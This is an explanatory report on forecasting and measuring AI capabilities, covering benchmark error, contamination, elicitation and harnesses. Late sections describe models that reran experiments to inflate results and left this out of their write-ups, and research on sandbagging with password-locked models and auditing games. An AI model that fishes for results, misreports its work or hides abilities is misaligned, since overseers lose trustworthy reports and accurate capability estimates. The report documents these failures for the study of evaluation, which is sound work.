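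METR's November estimate of 27 hours is close to the original median forecast, but the forecast was for the old tasks and METR used new, harder ones. The same models might well have had a longer horizon on the old set, which was so nearly saturated by March that the 95% interval for the 12-hour model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra's forecast may have been about right or considerably too low, and the published numbers aren't enough to tell which.

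### Could anyone have foreseen the Remote Labor Index results?

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that people paid for. Its score is the share of projects on which judges rate the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

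The index's earlier scores didn't help forecast this, because in October 2025 they were all near zero and from a single point in time. An observational scaling law would have needed the new model's scores on other tests. But the trend in time horizons was available, and a rough calculation shows what it implied.

In METR's formula, each doubling of the horizon adds $\beta$ to the log odds of success on every task. Suppose that the freelance projects behave like METR's tasks and are all equally hard. Starting from 2.5%, the score after 13 months would be:

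| Doubling time | If $\beta=0.75$ | If $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (long-run trend) | 9% | 14% |
| 135 days (estimate of August 2025) | 19% | 32% |
| 3.6 months (estimate of November 2026) | 28% | 49% |

The values of $\beta$ are invented, and freelance work includes much more than software. Still, the long-run trend predicts far less than 41.3% with either value. The faster trend that ryan_greenblatt had seen in 2025 predicts a large rise, but still too small a one. Only the most recent rate gives a range that includes the result, and METR published that rate after the rise had happened.

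How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when it is checked. Anthropic's table gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the top score nearly doubled with the release of one model. A forecast of 20–30% for autumn 2026 would have looked accurate until that release, when it would have become much too low.

A high rank on a general index also doesn't show that a model is good enough for a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two models at the top of its capabilities index.

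### One capability or several?

Any single index assumes that benchmarks mostly measure the same thing. Zhu (2026) tested this in *One Capability or Many?*, using a leaderboard from July 2026. The main analysis covers 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use.

Zhu fixed the hypotheses in advance and used two kinds of test. The structural test counts the separate factors in the scores. Under the rule chosen beforehand, it found only one, and the four economic benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own. The predictive test leaves out one economic benchmark at a time and predicts its scores from the other 11.

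| Information used | Share of variance predicted |
|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 46% |
| Average score on the other benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other benchmarks | 81% |

A single index provides most of the predictive accuracy, but three factors predict slightly better. The improvement is statistically clear for the linear methods, which fitted best. Methods based on decision trees gave the opposite result. The three factors also predicted most of the academic benchmarks better, so the extra information they carry isn't specific to economic tasks.

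For forecasting, the drop from 77% to 46% matters more than the gain from 77% to 81%. Someone who can run a new model on other benchmarks can predict its score much better than someone who knows only its release date and size. Release date accounts for only about half of the variation in the main factor. In Zhang and colleagues' data, three factors covered about 95% of the variation, and only the first clearly rose with compute. A forecast from compute or release date is therefore a forecast of general ability. It will be less reliable for abilities that depart from the general trend, as some dangerous ones may.

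### How thin the public record is

Outsiders would ideally combine these methods to forecast how much compute a given time horizon requires. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to build such a forecast and ended up auditing the data for it. The audit covers 62 systems up to August 2026, chosen for their relevance. Only seven had both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon.

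All 35 open-weight systems in the sample had compute estimates, but none had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a horizon, but 19 had no compute estimate, including all those released in 2026. A curve through the seven systems with both figures would depend on which developers disclosed their compute and when, and would include none of the newest models.

Changing the test tasks can also change the measured doubling time. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both its original task set and the January 2026 revision. Each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. If that ratio held throughout, changing the task set would shorten a seven-month doubling time to about 5.8 months with no change in the models. ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time is robust doesn't rule this out,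 because that analysis varied the human times but kept the same tasks. METR says the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

The record also depends heavily on METR, whose time horizons supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit. Those results share tasks, methods and any mistakes, so they don't count as 52 independent confirmations of a trend. METR also warns on its running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that limited capacity may delay measurements or lead it to skip some releases.

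Costa doesn't conclude that people should stop forecasting. Forecasters who give a date should name the exact test and its version, the harness and budget, and the systems on which both the predictor and the outcome are known. They should also explain how they will score the forecast if the test changes. Cotra's forecast gave a number, a range and a date, but it was still hard to score because METR changed its tasks.

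## How can a test score mislead through wording, chance or leaked questions?

Any errors in public benchmark scores carry over to forecasts based on those scores. The same model can score differently when testers reword the prompt or use a different set of equally difficult questions. It can also score well because its training data contained the answers.

### Wording

Soon after GPT-3 came out, researchers found that small choices in a few-shot prompt could greatly change its score. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested the 24 possible orders of four labelled examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of many sizes. Depending on the order, the models' performance ranged from no better than guessing to close to that of the best fine-tuned systems. Even larger models were sensitive to order, and an order that worked for one model could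 fail with another, so testers couldn't reuse one good order for every model.

This is partly because GPT-3 was biased towards certain answers whatever the question. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that it favoured answers that appeared near the end of the prompt or were common in pretraining text. To measure the bias, they replaced the question with a content-free input, such as "N/A", and recorded the probability of each answer. They then corrected the probabilities so that all answers would be equally likely for "N/A".

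Suppose that, with a given prompt, a model assigns "positive" a probability of 0.7 when the input is "N/A" and 0.6 when it is a real review. Dividing each answer's probability on the review by its probability on "N/A" gives 0.6/0.7 for "positive" and 0.4/0.3 for "negative". Rescaled to add up to one, these are 0.39 and 0.61, so the corrected answer is "negative". This kind of correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points and made the choice of prompt matter less.

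In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the format of few-shot prompts, such as spacing, capitalization and the punctuation between fields. In the most extreme case, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by 76 points between formats. The median spread over ten formats was about 7.5 points. How well a format worked for one model was only weakly related to how well it worked for another, so comparing two models with one fixed format may measure which model the format suits.

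Reasoning models are much less sensitive to wording, at least on multiple-choice questions. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with three prompts. One just asked for the answer, another set out a step-by-step method and told the model it was an expert instructor, and the last required a single-letter answer. No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between the prompts. GPT-5, for example, scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%.

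Scores that high leave little room for the prompt to change them, but two small models that scored around 60% also varied by no more than 1.5 points. The prompt probably matters little because all eight models write out their reasoning before they answer, even when told to give only a letter. Switching the reasoning off, which Ku could do for two of the models, lowered scores by up to 8 points.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) measured a wider range of models on MMLU and reports that sensitivity falls with model size and instruction tuning, and drops sharply when the prompt includes one demonstration instead of none. Sclar and colleagues found that sensitivity remained after these changes. Both findings can be true, since a smaller effect can still change a ranking. The order of examples also matters. *Order Matters* (2025) reports that good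 examples often give weak results in a bad order, and that it is hard to find an order that works well everywhere.

Current models' scores probably depend less on spaces and colons than on other choices in how a task is presented. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, concludes that later models do not need such careful examples but can still be sensitive to phrasing, the requested output format, the tools available and how a task is spread over several turns. In Ariel and colleagues' experiment, for example, whether demonstrations helped depended on how strictly the researchers enforced a short answer. Testers can try several reasonable prompts and publish the range of scores.

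### Chance

Ku's results for one of the small models, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, show how easily chance can look like an effect of wording.

| Prompt | Accuracy on 77 questions | Accuracy on 1,037 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 53.2% | 63.2% |
| Expert role and method | 59.7% | 61.7% |
| Single letter | 70.1% | 62.7% |

On the short test, the best prompt seemed to add 17 points, and the differences between prompts were statistically significant (p = 0.010). On the long test, those differences almost disappeared. Ku compared the prompts on eight models, so even if wording had no effect, there would be about an 8% chance of at least one result this strong.

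Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate the uncertainty in a score. The method treats the questions as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, because people usually care about the skill and not about those particular questions. If each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of a score $\bar s$ on $n$ questions is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\bar s\,(1-\bar s)}{n}}$$

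The science benchmark GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. For a model that scores 70%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/198}$, or about 3.3 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 64% to 76%. Halving the width would take four times as many questions, and narrowing the interval to one point either way would take about 8,000.

The formula is unreliable for perfect scores because it always gives them a standard error of zero. Kimi K2 Thinking got all 77 questions right on Ku's short test but scored 97.2% on the long one. A model that gets 97.2% of questions right has about an 11% chance of a perfect score on 77 equally hard, independent questions. Ku ran eight models with three prompts each, so a perfect score in at least one run was not very surprising.

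The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which is often false. MGSM consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German. Miller adds a term for questions in the same cluster:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{SE^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in cluster $c$. The new term is positive if questions in the same cluster tend to go right or wrong together. If the ten versions of a problem always had the same result, MGSM's 2,500 questions would be worth only 250. Miller calculated both errors for real models:

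| Test | What forms a cluster | Error if questions were independent | Clustered error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about the same passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | Questions about the same passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | Translations of the same problem | 0.86 | 1.62 |

Miller concludes that the intervals Meta published for Llama 3 on reading-comprehension tests are probably too narrow, because Meta ignored the clusters.

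Chance also affects the answers, because a model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities. On some tasks, a current model's answers still vary considerably from one run to the next. In *More Reader Data or a Better Teacher?* (2026), seven models released by October 2026 ranked the sentences of web pages by importance, twice per page. The typical correlation between a model's two rankings ranged from 0.70 to 0.97 across models.

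Repeating each question reduces this part of the error. If a model answers each question $K$ times and the tester averages the results, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

where $x$ is the model's chance of getting a question right and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single answer to that question. Suppose that the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes $\mathrm{Var}(x)=1/12$ and $\mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]=1/6$. On 198 questions, the standard error is then 3.6 points with one answer per question and 2.5 with four. Even unlimited repeats can't bring it below 2.1, because the remaining error comes from the choice of questions. Treating four answers to each of 198 questions as 792 separate results would make the error look too small.

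Some testers instead lower the sampling temperature, which makes the model choose its most probable token more often. Miller advises against this. On a true-or-false test, a temperature of zero turns a 60% chance of being right into a certain success and a 40% chance into a certain failure. Repeated answers then agree, but if the chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and more repeats can't reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. For tests without written reasoning, it is better to use the model's probability of giving the right answer as the score, which removes the random choice.

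To compare two models on the same questions, Miller recommends looking at the difference question by question. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out:

$$SE_{A-B}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(s_A,s_B)}$$

In an invented example, two models answer the 198 questions. They both answer the same 133 correctly and the same 41 incorrectly, while only model A gets another 18 right and only model B gets the remaining 6. Model A leads by 76.3% to 70.2%. If the tester ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions, the interval for the difference runs from −2.6 to +14.8 points, so the lead could easily be luck. Comparing the models question by question narrows the interval to between +1.3 and +10.8 points. This narrower interval can't be calculated from the published totals alone, which is a good reason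 for developers to release their results for each question.

Counting which model wins more benchmarks is a poor substitute for testing whether each lead is statistically significant. In an example Miller invented, one model leads by 2.5 points on MATH, which has 5,000 questions, while the other leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM. Only the lead on MATH is statistically significant, because HumanEval has just 164 problems and MGSM's questions are clustered in related groups.

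### Leaked questions

Repeating a test doesn't help if the model has already seen the answers. OpenAI tried to remove text that overlapped with the test sets from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. After training, Brown and colleagues therefore flagged every test question that shared a run of about 13 words with the training data and scored GPT-3 again on the rest. They flagged more than half of the questions on a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores hardly changed.

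Many of the flags were false alarms. For QuAC and other reading tests, the training data contained the passages but, in the cases the researchers inspected, not the questions and answers. If the score stays the same after the flagged questions are removed, leaks may still have made a difference, because the remaining questions may be easier, which would hide a drop.

OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for three random 50-character strings from each test question. It found that parts of BIG-bench had been included by accident and dropped that benchmark from its results. OpenAI deliberately included some of GSM8K's training problems, which are separate from its test problems, in GPT-4's pretraining data. It recommended treating the GSM8K score as something between a few-shot result and the result of full fine-tuning on the benchmark.

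String matching misses many leaks. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on agents that take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, summarises the known gaps. The search misses paraphrased questions and training sets derived from a benchmark in different words. Information about a hidden test can also leak even if developers never see the questions, when they score many versions of a model on it and keep the best. Suppose ten versions are equally good and chance gives each score a standard deviation of two points. The best score will be about three points too high on average.

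Newer checks look for similar meaning as well as identical text. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, searching for exact matches, near-duplicates and equivalent tasks. This should catch many paraphrases. But the comparison leaves out reference answers and scoring criteria, so it wouldn't detect an answer that leaked without its question. It also can't show what the starting model learned in pretraining, because it checks only the new training tasks.

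Outsiders usually can't search the training data, so they write new questions and see whether the score falls. In 2024, the data company Scale AI did this with GSM1k, about 1,200 new problems designed to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Accuracy was up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size. Frontier models showed little or no drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised those problems.

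A parallel test can miss small effects. Its questions differ from the original ones, so the tester can't compare results question by question. For a model that scores about 80% on both sets, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about three points either way. The comparison also depends on the new questions being as hard as the originals. And if a model has been trained on thousands of problems in the style of GSM8K, it will do well on both sets, so the gap between its scores won't reveal that training.

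Questions written after developers collected a model's training data avoid part of the problem. Ku's 77-question test came out in April 2025, after the stated data cutoff of every model in the study. The five strongest models averaged 98.4% on it and 98.0% on the 1,037 questions from other published tests, so leaked questions don't seem to explain the high scores. But a new test protects only against copies of its questions in the training data. New law school questions closely resemble old ones, and the training data of later models may include the 2025 test.

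A test can stay useful for longer if its owners keep the questions private. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) took its questions from two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the agents' work. The agents did all the engineering but made no substantial progress on the research questions. They were very unlikely to have memorised the answers, but two papers are a tiny sample and the grades depend on a few people's judgement.

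Running a private test on a closed model sends the questions to the developer's servers, so the test's secrecy depends on what the developer does with the prompts. Secrecy also makes it harder for others to find mistakes in the test, and mistakes are common. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, verified only one, judged three flawed, and lacked enough information to grade the other four.

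### Practising the type of question

A developer can raise a model's test score by training it on many questions of the same type, even if none of them come from the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They don't consider it cheating. Developers add question-and-answer data to pretraining because users want their questions answered, and many choose their data by checking what improves benchmark scores. But a comparison between two models then partly reflects how much each was trained on the test task.

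They tested 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. To compare models with different amounts of compute, they fitted

$$A=\alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C-c_e)+\theta N+r$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute, $c_e$ is the point where scores begin to rise and $r$ is the score from guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023, around when developers began to describe such practices in their reports, and 0 for earlier ones. The constant $\theta$ is then the advantage of newer models at the same compute.

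Next, they gave every model the same practice before testing it. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' advantage disappeared. In a second experiment, the researchers created a similar gap by fine-tuning only some copies of the older models, then removed it by fine-tuning all of them.

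| Comparison | Gap on MMLU | Gap on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| The same, after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over those without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after equal practice | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Results on two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, are the clearest evidence that this isn't memorisation. When the researchers scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to its text, newer models had no significant advantage. When they asked the model to choose from the same answers labelled A to D, newer models did much better than older ones. Leaked questions should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple-choice tests.

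The result for GSM8K is harder to interpret, because practice on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model mathematics as well as the style of the test. If the newer models had learned more mathematics in pretraining, equal practice could also close the gap by letting the older models catch up. In that case, the newer models' original advantage would have been real for anyone using the models as released.

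Giving models equal practice also makes their scores easier to predict from compute, because the scores depend less on each developer's choice of data. After equal practice, the formula explained 98.9% of the variation in MMLU scores, up from 94.3%, and 95.8% on GSM8K, up from 90.1%. With enough practice, smaller models also rise above chance on MMLU, so the sudden improvement that Du and colleagues linked to a loss threshold may partly reflect unfamiliarity with the format.

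Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the same remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model on each benchmark's training set, producing 1,464 models. The average agreement between benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks now put a given pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%.

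After this training, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. Some of the extra factors that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found in public benchmark results may therefore reflect differences in how much the models had already been trained for the tests. Base models' loss before fine-tuning also predicted their ranking afterwards, so loss forecasts are more useful for judging what a model could do after training on a task.

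Zhang and colleagues tested no model above 14 billion parameters. They also excluded six benchmarks where fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, so their selection favours tests on which the remedy works. They note that the ordinary score is still useful for judging how a model will perform as released.

The choice of practice material can affect a test score as much as the choice of model. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several collections. Its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Some benchmarks, such as AIME, have no official training set.

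Their alternative needs only one solved example. They use reinforcement learning on that example to teach the model the format. They then let the model practise on the test questions without the answers, rewarding each attempt that agrees with the majority of its attempts. The choice of example changed the result by less than a point. The model also scored almost the same on questions it hadn't practised on, so it wasn't just overfitting to the test.

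With this preparation, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B came close to versions that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. Those versions had led by 27 points on average in the published results. One exception, a model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead. Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the apparent gain in reasoning was familiarity with the task. But their method includes a good deal of reinforcement learning, so it may also give the base model some of the training that the fine-tuned versions had already received.

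Fine-tuning every model in the same way before a test can't fix contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers can still reproduce them afterwards. It also requires fine-tuning access, which outsiders often lack for the strongest closed models.

### A test that newer models had already seen

Epoch AI ran into contamination in a study published in October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The study tested whether models can invent a training method as good as one in a recent human-written paper. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model on feedback from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper, to improve on a strong existing method. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access.

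Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, and excluding out-of-scope gains, it achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models also reported inflated results. They repeated almost identical training runs, which gave chance more opportunities to make a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns at all. The final scores alone would not have revealed the reruns. Epoch's researchers found them by reading the transcripts and didn't count the resulting gains.

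Before Epoch finished the study, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It didn't credit the paper, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but none of these attempts matched the original result.

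Astra already knew the answer, so its higher score doesn't show that it is better than Sol at inventing methods. Knowing the method should have made the task easier, but the newer models still failed to match the paper, which suggests that they also had trouble carrying out an idea. This evidence comes from only a handful of attempts to reproduce one paper. Epoch plans to expand and repeat the study, and it will need papers that the new models haven't seen to test invention again.

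## When does a low score show that a model cannot do a task?

If a model solves a problem once and a checker confirms the solution, the model can solve that problem, unless the answer had leaked or the model guessed it. Later failures don't change this. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a different prompt, set of tools or amount of effort might have worked.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. In a test of French vocabulary, asking the model to answer like a professional translator is reasonable, but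 pasting in a French–English dictionary isn't. A tester therefore needs only one reasonable prompt that works to show that a model possesses a capability, but would have to rule out every reasonable prompt to show that it doesn't.

These definitions leave out abilities that appear only after fine-tuning. Those matter too if the developer releases the weights, because anyone can then fine-tune the model.

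### Ways to get more out of a model

Changing the prompt is the easiest kind of elicitation, and it greatly changed Mathstral's score on GSM8K. Many reasoning models also have an effort setting that controls how much they think. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on a set of puzzle games at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, with the same software.

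Another method is to let the model try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a probability $p=0.01$ of solving a task on each independent attempt, a hundred attempts give it a 63% chance of solving the task at least once. But a benchmark average of 1% could also mean that the model always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the others, in which case more attempts add nothing. Real models fall somewhere in between. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues found that one open model solved 15.9% of a set of real software problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. Extra attempts only help someone who can recognise the right answer. A hacker usually can, by checking whether the attack worked.

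Tools can change how a model approaches a task. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run its own code, the model wrote a separate set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it started with a route finder, then added a program for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had no such help. Joint performance is the relevant measure for a safety test if users will have the same tools.

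Fine-tuning is the strongest of these methods because it changes the model's weights. Training on a few correct examples can bring out an ability the model already has, but a large training set, such as the one Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used for GSM8K, may teach it a new one.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number that people need. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

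The two harnesses differ mainly in what information carries over between requests. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the history when it gets too long.

OpenAI had drawn attention to this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra:

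| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A plateau under one kind of elicitation is poor evidence that a model has reached its limit. On the standard harness, the last two increases in effort added only 4.5 and 3.4 points, so a tester who varied only effort could easily have concluded that the model was near its ceiling. Yet the same model scored above 96% with no extra reasoning when the harness was adapted to retain what it had already worked out. The adapted harness also cost less at every level of effort, so better elicitation doesn't have to be more expensive.

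The adapted harness contains no information about the games and is a reasonable form of elicitation in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense, so The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. There are also good reasons to keep the standard harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI in July that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they measure different things.

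Comparing scores from the two harnesses can mislead. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September in the same column. The July score came from the official harness, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. An eightfold rise in two months is still remarkable, but a reader of the table would think scores had risen from about 8% to almost 100%.

Forgetting probably also explains part of the earlier low scores in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Those scores looked like strong evidence that language models couldn't learn unfamiliar games. Forgetting is unlikely to explain them fully, because even with the better settings GPT-5.6 Sol stayed below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester.

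### What academic papers test

Published claims that AI can't do something often rest on weaker tests than these. *Frontier Lag* used a language model to select 18,574 papers from 112,303 research records dated January 2022 to April 2026. The selected papers tested named models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and programming. *Frontier Lag* then used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the tests.

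The median paper was 10.45 points behind the frontier, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap grew by about four points a year. However, fewer than a fifth of the papers with readable full text say when the tests took place. For the rest, the audit assumed a date 180 days before publication. If the delay was a year, the median gap is 3.8 points. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, it was 3.5. The lag seems real, but 10.45 may be much too high.

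Few papers describe the effort made to get a good result. Of 524 full texts on models that could reason, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Only 5.6% of full texts on models that could use tools reported whether the model had access to any, and about 1% gave all the settings that applied. Even so, an estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general.

*Frontier Lag* also gives a rough illustration of how such choices can compound. It starts from a published score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, and arrives at 9.9% after nine downgrades. Six of the nine steps are estimates, and the other three also switch to an older model, so they don't isolate the effect of the settings.

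Nobody has rerun the papers' tests on newer models, so the audit doesn't show that any particular conclusion is wrong. It also found no clear sign that papers with negative conclusions tested weaker models than papers with positive ones. But the lag weakens negative conclusions more, because current models may succeed at a task an old model failed, while an old model's success is enough to show that AI can do the task.

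### Models trained to hide an ability

A model could also do badly on purpose. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines sandbagging as intentional underperformance that hides a model's true capabilities, "often to avoid additional oversight or intervention". Naturally occurring sandbagging is hard to study because a researcher who sees a low score doesn't know whether the model has a hidden ability. So researchers build models with an ability they know is there.

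Greenblatt and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering MMLU questions. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. The models' performance with the password showed how much ability there was to recover.

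On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. One worked solution can't teach a model mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. Recovering performance on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

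Training on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also unlocked the model's hidden abilities in the other areas, usually even when each area had its own password. Training on a task where the model's ability had not been hidden was much less effective.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed it but often stayed far below the ceiling, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude to bring out dangerous abilities.

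Good demonstrations may not exist for an ability beyond that of human experts. A tester who can still recognise a correct answer can use reinforcement learning instead. This recovered most of the hidden ability in code, but it did poorly in mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which solved too few problems for the training to build on. It could do poorly for the same reason on a model that hides its ability completely.

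Most of these models learned to hide their abilities in a short round of fine-tuning, which may be easy to undo. In a toy task with very small networks, models that had hidden the ability from the start of training could still be unlocked, but this took two to four times as many examples.

### The auditing games

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could tell a sandbagging model from an honest one. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password had to raise each of these models' scores by at least 10 points on at least one test, to ensure that the model was hiding some ability. The other three models were honest, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

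| Phase | Methods allowed to the blue team | Time | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading transcripts, prompting, measuring internal activity | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | The same, plus fine-tuning | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the blue team missed one sandbagger and accused all three honest models, largely because their odd habits looked suspicious in the transcripts. It would have got three right by calling every model honest. The sandbaggers that imitated a real weaker model showed few signs of sandbagging, since they made the kind of mistakes that such a model makes. Probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception, worked better than reading transcripts, but the double negatives triggered them too.

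Fine-tuning on one correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a rise didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This is a serious problem for detecting sandbagging but much less of one for measuring what a model can do, because the higher score is the better estimate whether or not the model was sandbagging.

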